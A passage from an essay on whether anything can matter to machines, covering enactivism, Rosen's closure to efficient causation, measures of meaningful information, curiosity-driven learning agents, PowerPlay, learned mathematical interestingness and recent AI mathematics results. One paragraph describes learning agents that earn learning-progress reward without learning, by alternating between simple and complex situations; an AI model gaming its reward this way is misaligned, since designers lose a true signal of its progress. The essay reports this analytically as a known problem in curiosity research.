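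In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this account. A cell either still produces itself or is dead, so self-production alone doesn't explain how a living cell could be doing better or worse. He added *adaptivity*, which means that a system acts to turn back when its condition drifts towards the limits of what it can survive. A bacterium that swims away from a toxin is adaptive in this sense.

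The enactivist account explains how things can be good or bad for a system without a designer deciding which they are. It is less clear that whatever is bad for a system also matters *to* it. A candle flame also keeps itself going through its own activity, by melting the wax that feeds it, yet few people would call a draught a problem for the flame. Enactivists answer that a flame neither makes its own parts nor regulates itself. That is a real difference in organisation, but they need a further argument to show that this difference is what makes things matter.

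### Computers that don't give a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland also thought that nothing matters to computers, but for another reason. In a 1979 article on understanding language, he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that people can follow many stories only because they know what it is like to have their own self-respect at risk. In later essays he traced this kind of caring to *commitment*, in which people hold themselves to a standard and take responsibility for meeting it. Suppose a scientist gets a result that her theory rules out. If she is committed to getting things right, she checks her instruments and repeats the experiment. If the result stands, she gives up the theory, even if she has spent her career on it.

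Commitment, in Haugeland's sense, does not depend on metabolism. A bacterium keeps itself alive without holding itself to any standard, so being alive is not enough for commitment. People also sometimes keep commitments that kill them. Nothing in his account rules out commitment in a machine without a metabolism, although he was sure that the computers he knew had none.

Haugeland also claims that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the program as meaningful. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, disagrees. On Müller's view, the processor's switches pass through a series of states that people describe as following a program, much as a vending machine takes coins and delivers a can. A washing machine can clean clothes, but when it displays "End", this means something only to its owner. If Müller is right,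 computers are even further from commitment than Haugeland thought, because one has to understand a rule to hold oneself to it.

### From staying alive to finding what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, turn the enactivist view into an argument about the ability to solve problems. *Relevance realization* is their term for the process by which an organism picks out what is relevant to it and so turns an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem. They hold that every organism can do this, including bacteria, and that no algorithm can. Their argument has six main steps:

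1. An algorithm works in a "small world", in which somebody has fixed the possible symbols, operations and problems in advance. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody can list everything that may turn out to be relevant.
2. In a large world, a system has to frame a problem before it can apply rules to it, and an algorithm cannot do this for itself.
3. What is relevant for a system depends on the system's own goals.
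4. Only a system that must keep producing itself, and may fail, has goals of its own.
5. An organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it define and change one another, so nobody can state all of them in advance.
6. No formal description can capture such a process completely, so the process is not an algorithm.

They use two swimmers to illustrate how opportunities depend on the organism. A porpoise glides through water, but a paramecium is so small that water is like thick syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. An organism's actions also change its opportunities and goals. When a bacterium follows a trail of sugar into a toxin, escape becomes its priority, and moving away exposes it to different chemicals.

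Jaeger and colleagues allow that a program can imitate parts of this process, but they argue that no program could ever capture all of it. They conclude that agency and cognition are not forms of computation.

### Small worlds and borrowed goals

A computer's basic operations are fixed in advance, but that doesn't determine which problems it can work on. Similarly, the English alphabet has only 26 letters, but nobody could have listed in advance everything people would write with them. Language models turn vague requests into specific tasks that no programmer foresaw, and the planning program described by Dai and colleagues adopted new categories and actions. Jaeger and colleagues would call this mimicry because programmers supplied the framework, if only indirectly. By that standard, the bacterium's behavior would also be mimicry, because evolution supplied its framework.

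Jaeger and colleagues' description of the bacterium creates a difficulty for the claim about framing. They say that it has few alternative courses of action and very little flexibility, and that its responses are habits that evolved by trial and error over countless generations. The bacterium therefore inherits a framing that usually works, rather than framing a problem before acting on it. If this counts as solving the problem of relevance, then the ability to frame new problems can't be what separates bacteria from algorithms. Jaeger and colleagues also argue from a regress of relevance judgments, much as Dreyfus did, but an inherited habit ends that regress.

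That leaves goals as the possible difference. Jaeger and colleagues hold that a system without wants could never pick out what is relevant for itself. The words "for itself" make this almost true by definition. But a fact can also be relevant to a goal that somebody else has set, as R3Con's search for Dracula's victims showed. Even if nothing is relevant *for* a system without goals of its own, it doesn't follow that such a system must be bad at finding what is relevant for other people, which one would need to show to make significance a part of capability.

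### Three parts that make one another

Jaeger and colleagues rely heavily on the idea that goals, actions and opportunities define one another. Mutual definitions are common in computing. A program can define a whole number as even when it is 0 or the number before it is odd, and as odd when the number before it is even. To find out whether 3 is odd, the program checks whether 2 is even, then whether 1 is odd, then whether 0 is even, which it is. These circular definitions work because each step leads to a smaller number, until the program reaches 0.

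A cell seems to be harder to describe, because it needs enzymes to make enzymes and there is no smallest case at which to stop. The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) made this circle the defining property of life. He borrowed a distinction from Aristotle, for whom marble is the *material cause* of a statue and the sculptor is its *efficient cause*. Organisms take in materials from outside, but Rosen held that they are *closed to efficient causation*, meaning that whatever does the work inside an organism is itself a product of the organism. His account comes down to three equations:

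B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

A stands for the incoming food and energy, and f for the metabolism that turns them into B, the cell's network of chemicals. Φ is a repair process that uses B to renew f. Something must also renew Φ, and adding a separate repairer for it would start an endless series of repairers. Rosen avoided this by having B, which the cell already produces, renew Φ.

Rosen argued that no Turing machine could compute a model of such a system. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, did what he thought impossible. They used the lambda calculus, a notation that the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s. It can express everything that a Turing machine can compute, and it allows the same expression to be a function in one place and an input in another. If "f A" means f applied to A, substituting the equations into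 one another leaves a single condition:

f = ((f A) f)(f A)

A solution to this is a *fixed point*, something that an operation leaves unchanged. The fixed point of "halve it and add 3", for instance, is 6. The lambda calculus contains an expression, Y, that produces a fixed point for any operation. Y therefore produces a suitable f, from which B and Φ follow. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) accepts their solution.

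The expansion of this f never ends, because each expansion begins with another f. Rosen's definition of a simulation required the machine to halt with an answer. Mossio and colleagues reply that programs that never halt are ordinary in computing, and that a finite program can describe an endless process.

A much simpler program also satisfies the equations, and it does halt. Let X be a function that returns X whatever input it receives, which takes about two lines of code. If f, B and Φ are all X, then X(A) = X and X(X) = X, so all three equations hold. Rosen could fairly object that metabolism and repair are different things in a cell. But he would then need to add conditions to the equations, because a computer can satisfy them as they stand, and satisfying them doesn't make anything alive.

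### Rosen's defenders

Several writers have defended Rosen by arguing that his circle is *impredicative* and that no algorithm can handle impredicative definitions. Such a definition picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" refers to everyone in the room. Mossio and colleagues give two answers, and both seem right. The first is that Rosen's equations define three things in terms of one another, not in terms of a collection to which they belong. The second is that computers can deal with impredicative definitions anyway. System F, a logical system that allows them, has guided the design of programming languages.

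Rosen's distinction between a model and a simulation gave him a better defence. A true model must have the same pattern of efficient causes as the thing it models. Many different parts of a cell act as efficient causes, but in a Turing machine only the reading head does, and nobody has built a Turing machine that makes its own reading head. When a computer runs the three programs, one processor executes all of them, and they are only data that it moves about. Mossio and colleagues accept this, and agree that life is "definitely not computable" in Rosen's sense. A computer can therefore calculate what a self-producing system would do without producing itself.

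Rosen's critics also question how much his theory establishes about cells. According to Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, the claim that an organism must make its own catalysts is uncontroversial, and the dispute is about Rosen's logic and his claim that organisms can't be simulated. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) finds that the last link in the circle doesn't follow from the rest of the system, although Rosen believed it did, and proposes assuming it instead. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) questions whether Rosen's systems differ in kind from sets of chemicals that help produce one another. It also notes that his systems have no membrane and that he never worked through a chemical example.

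Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, raises a problem for enactivists who cite Rosen to show that computers cannot reproduce life. Rosen's argument assumes that one can describe a living system without reference to change over time or to what the system is made of, and enactivists reject both assumptions.

Jaeger and colleagues use the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's later version of Rosen's theory. In this version the circle stays closed, but the particular form of each part can change. *Closing the Loop* (2024) describes this as a way to model adaptation and evolution. Jaeger and colleagues stress that no part can start working until all of them are present, and contrast this with ordinary recursion, where processes merely feed back on each other. But a programmer can start a program with all its parts in place, and every cell alive today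 also started that way, because it came from an earlier cell.

Their final step, from what nobody can state in advance to what no algorithm can do, is also open to question. Algorithms can be unpredictable too, since no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. And an incomplete description can still capture an ability. A simulated bacterium might find simulated sugar even if the program left out most of the water molecules. Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but they don't identify any relevant fact that a given program must miss, whereas Gödel's proof supplies a specific unprovable statement.

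### A simulated cell and a hungry robot

Suppose a computer simulates a cell in detail and the simulated membrane bursts. The program records a death, but the computer keeps running undamaged, and somebody can reload the cell from a saved copy. Nothing was at stake for the computer, though one might still think something was at stake for the simulated cell.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reject this idea. They follow the philosopher John Searle, who remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. Their case rests on consciousness, which they believe depends on metabolism, not computation. But some simulations are also instances of what they simulate. A simulated game of chess, for example, is a game of chess. Müller mentions the possibility that minds are like this, so that modeling one would produce one. If stakes come from self-maintenance,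 having something at stake seems closer to rain than to chess, because the simulated cell depends on electricity and memory chips that it does nothing to maintain.

A physical machine could avoid this objection. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that went back to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. But a tortoise with a flat battery is intact, and its owner can recharge it a year later, while a mouse that has starved to death cannot be revived. A machine more like the mouse would have to keep making its own replacement parts and fall apart if it stopped.

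Bishop and Nasuto argue that engineers could not reach this kind of closure by adding mechanical parts one at a time. They say that a system either has closure or lacks it, and that adding parts brings a machine no nearer to it, just as shorter and shorter straight lines never become a curve. But an all-or-nothing property can appear when the last part is added. People holding hands in a line do not form a partial ring, but they form a complete one when the two at the ends join hands.

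Bishop and Nasuto allow that an artificial system with the right physical organisation might be conscious. Rosen was also less strict about life than some of his followers. *Integral Biomathics* quotes his remark that inanimate systems can show any property an organism has. These writers require a certain organisation. If engineers could build it, "living" would become a broader category, and things might matter to some machines.

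There is little reason to think that making a machine's existence precarious would make it more capable. An owner could make a chess program's existence precarious by promising to delete it after its first defeat. Unless the program was written to respond to the threat, it would play the same moves as before.

### What information is worth to a forager

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, have tried to measure stakes. The usual theory of information counts how much one thing reveals about another, regardless of whether it matters to anyone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful to a system only if the system needs it to keep itself in existence. To apply this idea to any physical system, they first define its *viability* at a chosen later time:

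V = Σ over all states x of p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system will be in state x at that time. V is the negative of *entropy*, which measures how widely the probability is spread. V is 0 if the system is certain to be in one state, and −3 bits if it is equally likely to be in any of eight states. Living things keep to a tiny fraction of the arrangements their atoms could take, so when they die and decay, their entropy rises and V falls. V describes a system's condition at one moment, not how long it lives.

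The next step is to scramble what the system knows about its surroundings and see what happens:

value of the information = V with the information intact − V after scrambling all of it

amount of meaningful information = the fewest bits one can leave unscrambled without changing V

Moving rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value to it. Likewise, a hurricane lasts about as long over one stretch of warm ocean as over another. But if someone moves birds that have hidden food for the winter to an unfamiliar forest, many will starve, so what they remembered about the old forest was valuable to them.

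Kolchinsky and Wolpert work through an example with a simulated forager. It lives in a row of five locations, starts in the middle, and knows exactly where the only piece of food is. The food is equally likely to be in any of the five locations, so the forager has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about where it is. The forager moves one location at a time towards where it believes the food is, and eats as soon as it is within one location of the food. If it doesn't eat within five steps, it dies.

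From location 3, the forager can eat at once if the food is at 2, 3 or 4. It gains nothing from telling these three apart and only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the information needed to distinguish them is:

0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 0.46 + 0.46 + 0.44 ≈ 1.37 bits

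About 60 per cent of what the forager knows is therefore meaningful to it.

If all the information is scrambled, the forager believes the food is at a random location. It starves if the food is at one end (a chance of 2 in 5) and it doesn't set off towards that end (3 in 5), so it dies in 6 of every 25 runs. Because there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive, the model gives death an extra 100 bits of entropy. The value of the information is 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits of viability for each bit the forager has. In another version, the forager walks away from the food. The amount of meaningful information is still 1.37 bits, but its value is −13.7, because this forager would do better if it knew nothing.

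Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid measures that depend on a goal chosen by a scientist, and they partly succeed, since nobody has to specify a goal for the bird. But they acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, and normally also when to measure it and where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. They defend viability as less arbitrary than an ordinary goal because it applies to everything from rocks to galaxies and because an agent must nearly always continue to exist to achieve anything else. But low entropy is only a rough guide to survival. They note that a human being and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the formula would show no loss if one turned into the other.

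Their example also shows how much this measure differs from the enactivist view. The forager exists only as a short computer program and produces none of its own parts, yet the formula assigns it 1.37 bits of meaningful information. Either information can be meaningful to something that isn't alive, or meaningfulness in this sense is not enough for anything to matter.

### Caring about things that do not help

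If someone scrambled everything a retired number theorist knew about the Riemann hypothesis, she would probably live just as long. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula would therefore count her life's work as meaningless to her, while her immune system's record of measles might count as meaningful even though she never thinks about it. People also act against their own survival, as when they go on hunger strike or run into burning houses for their children. Some animals do too, such as Pacific salmon, which swim upstream to spawn and then die.

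Jaeger and colleagues treat survival as only the lower limit of what can be good or bad for an organism, and expect more complex creatures to evolve further goals. This is a plausible account of how such goals arose, and reproduction explains the salmon's behavior. But if a goal can matter to someone even when it works against their survival, then helping them survive isn't why it matters. Staying alive might still be a condition for having any goals, but this is a weaker claim, and the hunger striker's case isn't evidence for it.

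In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo and two co-authors suggest another answer, which is that habits and ways of life maintain themselves much as bodies do. A smoker's habit persists because every cigarette strengthens it, even though it harms the smoker's body. Being a mathematician might be such a way of life, since the number theorist keeps it up by doing mathematics and could lose it if she stopped. This account covers far more of what people care about. It also makes metabolism less important, because a robot could have habits that fade without practice.

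Jaeger and colleagues close with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people's moral reasons depend on what they care about. Caring in Frankfurt's sense is much closer to Haugeland's commitment than to a bacterium's need for sugar. The number theorist holds herself to a standard of proof that her body doesn't require, and a gap in an argument may upset her more than a missed meal.

The claim that things matter only to living systems is also a problem for the view that caring is part of intelligence. If the claim is true, every capable machine that isn't alive shows that a system can have at least that much ability even though nothing matters to it. This goes beyond Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, in which the machine still has a final goal. Jaeger and colleagues can resist the conclusion only by denying that such machines really solve problems, but it is hard to dismiss R3Con's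 13 correct names on the ground that R3Con has no metabolism.

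## Programs and people that set their own problems

Since the 1970s, researchers have been building programs that, unlike R3Con, choose what to work on next. If such a program can pick good problems by an explicit rule, a computational theory can cover the choice of topic, which Turing left out. Whether the theory would also cover significance depends on what the rule measures.

### Practising what is getting easier

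A robot in an unfamiliar room could practise thousands of things. A simple rule would send it wherever its predictions are worst, since that is where it knows least. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) explains that this works in orderly surroundings but fails where the world is too complex for the robot's learning program, because the robot can get stuck there. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues made robots follow *learning progress* instead, which is the rate at which an agent's errors on a task are falling. The program records its errors on each task, subtracts the later average from the earlier one, and practises the task with the biggest drop. For example:

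| Task | Earlier error | Later error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, already learned | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B, partly learned | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C, guessing random digits | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Learning progress selects task B. Once the agent has mastered B, its progress there falls to zero and it moves on. A rule that seeks high error selects task C, where the agent will always be wrong nine times out of ten because nobody can predict a random digit.

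The rule needs little computation, but *The Curious U* points out that it is optimal only under specific assumptions and that researchers have not agreed on a formula. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) adds that learning progress is difficult to calculate and that the agent has to spend time testing itself. Luck can also look like progress. If somebody guesses ten coin tosses and then ten more, there is a one in four chance that they will get at least two more right the second time, which would look just like task B's drop of 0.20.

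Some agents have earned credit for progress without learning anything. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) describes how an agent can alternate between a simple situation and a complex one, so that its average error repeatedly rises and falls. Comparing errors only within the same task prevents this. Forgetting causes a different problem. If the agent's error on task A rose from 0.05 to 0.30, its learning progress would be −0.25, and it would avoid A just when it needed practice. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend ignoring the minus sign. CURIOUS, a program by Cédric Colas and colleagues, already does so, according to *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025).

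None of these repairs helps if task C is hard but learnable. Someone who has just started learning Chinese may understand no conversations for months, and their record will look the same as that of someone guessing random digits. The agent in *Control What You Can* (2019) focuses on surprising events while its successes are still too rare to show a trend. This helps an agent get started, but it probably doesn't help with a long plateau later.

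Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people follow such a rule. They showed 382 people four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 required guesses on each family, people made 250 more on whichever families they chose. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

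People who expected a test made 37 per cent of their guesses on the random family, which nobody could learn. Those without a goal made 23 per cent of their guesses there and 33 per cent on the easiest family. Even so, 52 of the 186 people without a goal mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test. Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices from their recent success rate on each family and the change in that rate. For more than 70 per cent of people in each group, a model using both measures was better than a model using either alone.

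Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three families, compared with 35 per cent of those mainly drawn to difficulty. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not assign people to these strategies, and quick learners have more progress to follow. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues also found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning more from it, though novelty attracted them too.

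The experiment works partly because nobody needs to know what an imaginary monster eats. Learning progress measures how well a problem suits the learner at the moment. A medical student who chose what to study strictly by learning progress would drop a disease as soon as she stopped getting better at diagnosing it, no matter how many patients had it.

### Saved bits and invented tasks

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a more general version of the idea. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it has observed and done, and keeps trying to compress this record. Whenever it finds a way to store the same record in fewer bits, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A learning algorithm then chooses actions that should lead to more such savings.

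Suppose part of the record is a string of 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. An agent that notices the pattern might replace the string with a 50-bit instruction and earn a reward of 950. It earns nothing more from that string, because it already knows the pattern. An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to compress, and an agent watching white noise on a screen can never compress what it sees, so both get bored. Schmidhuber also gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that allows many observations of falling objects to be stored in fewer bits.

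Schmidhuber recommends building this curiosity into an agent because outside rewards are often rare, and a better explanation of the past should help with whatever comes later. But *compression progress* rewards every saved bit equally. A sentence reporting that a drug works takes up far less storage than an hour of film of a rippling curtain, so the agent could earn more reward by learning to predict the curtain.

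Schmidhuber's later program invents tasks as well. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, starts with a simple problem solver and a language for describing tasks, each with its own test of success. The program then searches for pairs that consist of a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

1. The old solver cannot do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
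3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

The search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check. At first, PowerPlay may accept a task as trivial as copying its input. If the solver learns to copy in general, further copying tasks fail the first condition, and the program has to find a different task, perhaps reversing the input. A new task can also be an old one that must be solved with less time or memory. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum saving, since the program could otherwise spend its time on one tiny improvement after another.

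PowerPlay produces a growing list of tasks and a solver that can do them all. Schmidhuber hopes that these skills will help with problems from outside, as skills that children pick up in play help them later. He also mentions the complaint that scientists invent problems to suit their methods, and says that PowerPlay formalises this practice. This is also its weakness, because it adopts a task for being new and within reach, and would pass over an important problem for any easier one it had not yet solved. Every task also comes with a test, so the program could not start from a couple's vague sense that their flat is cramped.

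### Goals that nobody needs

People often set themselves goals with no obvious use. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the example of Bruce Masters, who doggedly pursued an arbitrary goal and had visited a world record 46,495 pubs by 2014. It also describes a 2023 experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with children aged four and five. Some pencils on a wall were within easy reach, and the children had to jump for others. Most children took an easy one when the researchers asked for a pencil, but the children preferred to jump when they were invited to play.

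Gershman proposes a rule for agents that choose their own reward function. The agent picks a place or situation as its goal and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it. It chooses between possible goals by *expected prediction error*:

appeal of a goal = value the agent would really get by pursuing it − value it currently expects

In the five-cell corridor, the right-hand end is worth 0.9 to an agent in the middle. If the agent doesn't yet know the way and expects nothing, the end's appeal is also 0.9. The appeal falls to 0.3 when practice has raised the agent's expectation to 0.6, and to 0 once the agent knows the way. A goal on the far side of a wall is worth nothing, so an agent that expects nothing from it has no reason to try. The rule also protects against an agent that cheats by declaring everything rewarding, because it would soon expect reward everywhere and nothing would exceed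 its expectations.

The agent cannot look up the first number in the formula, because if it knew the real value, it would already expect that value. So it has to estimate how wrong its expectations are. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The agent's goals are also much simpler than most goals that people invent.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected richer goals. They let people explore a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and asked each person to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated the resulting 98 games by hand into short programs that calculate the score as somebody plays. These programs can contain words such as "then" and "until", so a goal can depend on what happened earlier.

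Five of the 126 types of game component, most of them related to throwing, made up almost half of all the components people used, but half of the types appeared only once. People relied on common sense. Many games involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program that generates new games. It learned to score games by comparing the human ones with scrambled versions, using 89 measurable features. It then mutated and recombined games, keeping the best of each kind. One hundred other people rated a mixture of human and generated games without knowing which was which. When a generated game was of the same broad kind as a human one, the ratings did not differ significantly on any of seven scales, including fun and creativity. Generated games of kinds no participant had invented scored about 1.4 points lower for seeming human,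 on a five-point scale, and about one point lower for being fun to play.

The program's scores predicted which games people would find fun and easy to understand, but the games it scored highest seemed less creative, probably because they were the most typical. Some games contained pointless details, such as multiplying part of the score by 0.4. The program captures much of what makes a game look like something a person would invent, but it doesn't play the games, and it selects fun ones only because of its learned score. Davidson and colleagues also don't see how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program of this kind, and most of what matters to people resembles doing well in school more than throwing a ball into a bin.

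### Marks for mathematical merit

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM rated new concepts for merit, much as Turing had suggested. Lenat wrote 243 rules of thumb to guide it through elementary set theory and number theory. A later program, HR (2000), built concepts with a small set of construction rules and rated them by simple formulas, such as how few steps a concept took to build.

In these programs, people decided what counted as a merit. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a program learn how to score ideas instead. Their environment, FERMAT, starts with a few basic ideas and has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, which an automatic prover then tries to settle. For example, one rule turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means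 that x divides y. A scoring program rates each new idea, and FERMAT mostly develops the ideas with high scores. A language model writes many scoring programs and keeps revising the most successful ones.

A scoring program succeeds if it leads FERMAT to items on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems, which the researchers took from an introductory book on number theory. The average number that FERMAT rediscovered in a one-minute run was:

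| How FERMAT rates ideas | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| no rating (random choice) | 4.68 | 4.44 |
| HR's best single formula | 8.23 | 8.55 |
| evolved scoring program | 10.23 | 22.41 |
| evolved scoring program with reusable parts | 9.62 | 23.98 |

Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved programs found about five times as many items as random choice did, including powers and prime numbers. The results varied too much between runs to show whether reusable parts helped. The learned marks overrated equality, which led FERMAT to produce many redundant or empty statements. By the time FERMAT found prime numbers, it had usually collected so much else that it did little with them.

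Learned marks speed up the search. But the researchers' list determines which marks are good, so the program learns what a textbook author already considered worth including. The experiment does not test whether the same marks would lead to anything new that mathematicians value.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* uses mathematicians' choices more directly. Its data include 3,205 theorems marked as main results by contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, as well as lists of important theorems and named theorems. A statistical model scores theorems on features that a computer can measure. Theorems score higher if their proofs are long compared with their statements, rest on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several areas of mathematics.

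The model ranks a theorem marked as a main result above an unmarked one from the same area 78 per cent of the time. The figure is 83 per cent for the lists and the named theorems. The model can also predict which theorems curators will add to the lists. Those added within the next two and a half years typically ranked above 87 to 89 per cent of the candidates.

The paper also measures how much of this interest mathematicians share. A single set of weights keeps 91 per cent of the model's above-chance predictive power for the main results, 98 per cent for named theorems and 99 per cent for the lists. Algebra, probability and other areas do not need separate weights, though individual authors have small, stable preferences. So for finished theorems, "interesting to mathematicians" seems to describe something fairly definite.

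But a mathematician looking for a problem doesn't have a finished theorem, and some of the most useful features come from the proof. The statement alone was almost no help in ordinary research papers, where a model that used only statements ranked a result featured in the introduction above another from the same paper just 53 per cent of the time. The model was also poor at telling the real theorem from slightly altered versions, and it could not judge definitions well until other people had used them. The model can partly replace the faculty in Turing's footnote, but mostly after somebody has chosen a topic and proved something about it.

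### Rewarding something other than the purpose

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) explain why a designer who wants a useful program might still reward it for learning progress, saved bits or surprise. They distinguish an agent's *fitness*, a score that an outside process gives to its whole life, from the reward that the agent learns from. They search for the reward function that produces the highest average fitness across many environments. One candidate copies fitness, so the best reward function can never do worse than that one, and it can do much better.

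In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness depends only on eating, but it cannot eat when thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that outperformed the best reward based only on fitness included a penalty for being thirsty. If the penalty was too large, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

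A second experiment, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report, had a more dramatic result. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Over 10,000 steps, the same learning program had very different success with different rewards:

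| Reward | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| only for eating | 1.1 |
| none, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| partly for eating, but mostly for actions it has not tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck because its model of the world wrongly predicts food in places where it has found food before. A reward for neglected actions keeps it exploring, although exploring doesn't directly increase its fitness. This inner reward makes up for a limitation of the bird, since one that fully understood how worms appear could do just as well by pursuing worms alone.

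Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain human tastes in a similar way. Over a long time, evolution has favored animals that want food, because food helps them reproduce, while each individual knows where food is today. An animal that wants food for its own sake can use both this inherited desire and its own knowledge without working out how each meal affects its number of descendants.

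Goals and ability separate less cleanly here than in the corridor, where moving the reward changed where the agent went but not how well it planned. In this experiment, changing the reward made the agent more than 370 times better at what its designers wanted, with the same learning program. Braithwaite seems to have been partly right that a machine needs something like appetites to learn well. But the appetite in this experiment is a number in a formula, which works whether or not the bird cares about anything.

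### Moving the goal up one level

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that any of the programs sets its own goals. Each one follows a rule that a person wrote, such as "maximise learning progress" or "find a task you can't yet do". The tasks it picks are only subgoals of that higher-level goal.

Gershman concedes a formal version of this point. Any agent that chooses its own reward can be rewritten as an ordinary agent with one fixed reward, if its inner state counts as part of its environment. For example, an animal that values food only when hungry has a changing reward for food but a fixed reward for eating while hungry.

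By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any behaviour, including a person's, can be described as maximising some fixed reward. The existence of such a description therefore can't distinguish agents that set their own goals from agents that don't.

The objection is stronger as a claim about where goals come from. A common reply is that people are in the same position. People evolved a taste for sugar and company, and they got many of their other interests from parents and teachers. Nobody chose the preferences that guided their first choices. If starting from unchosen preferences means that PowerPlay's tasks are not its own, then a number theorist's interest in the Riemann hypothesis is not the theorist's own either.

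I find this convincing about where the goals come from, but it overlooks a difference between the programs. PowerPlay applies its designer's conditions every time it evaluates a task, whereas the simulated bird has no access to fitness. The bird would get the same reward for unfamiliar actions even if they stopped leading to worms. The designers' purpose explains the bird's goals but is not one of them. People are like the bird in this way: the number theorist wants a proof, whatever curiosity did for her ancestors' survival, so her goal did not just move up a level.

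There may also be nobody at the upper level who cares about anything. A designer usually cares how a program turns out, but evolution does not, and "fitness" only measures which organisms leave descendants. If things can only be significant to somebody, natural selection can explain how creatures came to care about things, but it is not itself a source of significance. It may not even explain what makes something an agent, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that an evolutionary account alone cannot.

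People can also come to criticise the standards they grew up with. A man whose parents taught him both obedience and honesty may decide that obedience matters less than they said, because it would require him to lie. An agent that only maximises learning progress has no other standard by which to criticise that goal. This difference comes from people having several standards that can conflict, and a designer could give a program several too.

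## Tests of choosing problems against tests of solving them

Language models have learned many human standards from their training text, and by late 2026 they were also solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Researchers have begun to test whether the same models are good at choosing problems. These tests bear more directly than the art students' drawings did on whether choosing and solving can be separated in performance.

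### Answers to other people's questions

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found jointly with Claude, the company's AI. Of two machines that answer whether the hypothesis is true by printing only "yes" or only "no" and then stopping, the one that prints "yes" is therefore correct. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes an earlier shock, OpenAI's announcement on 8 September of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year.

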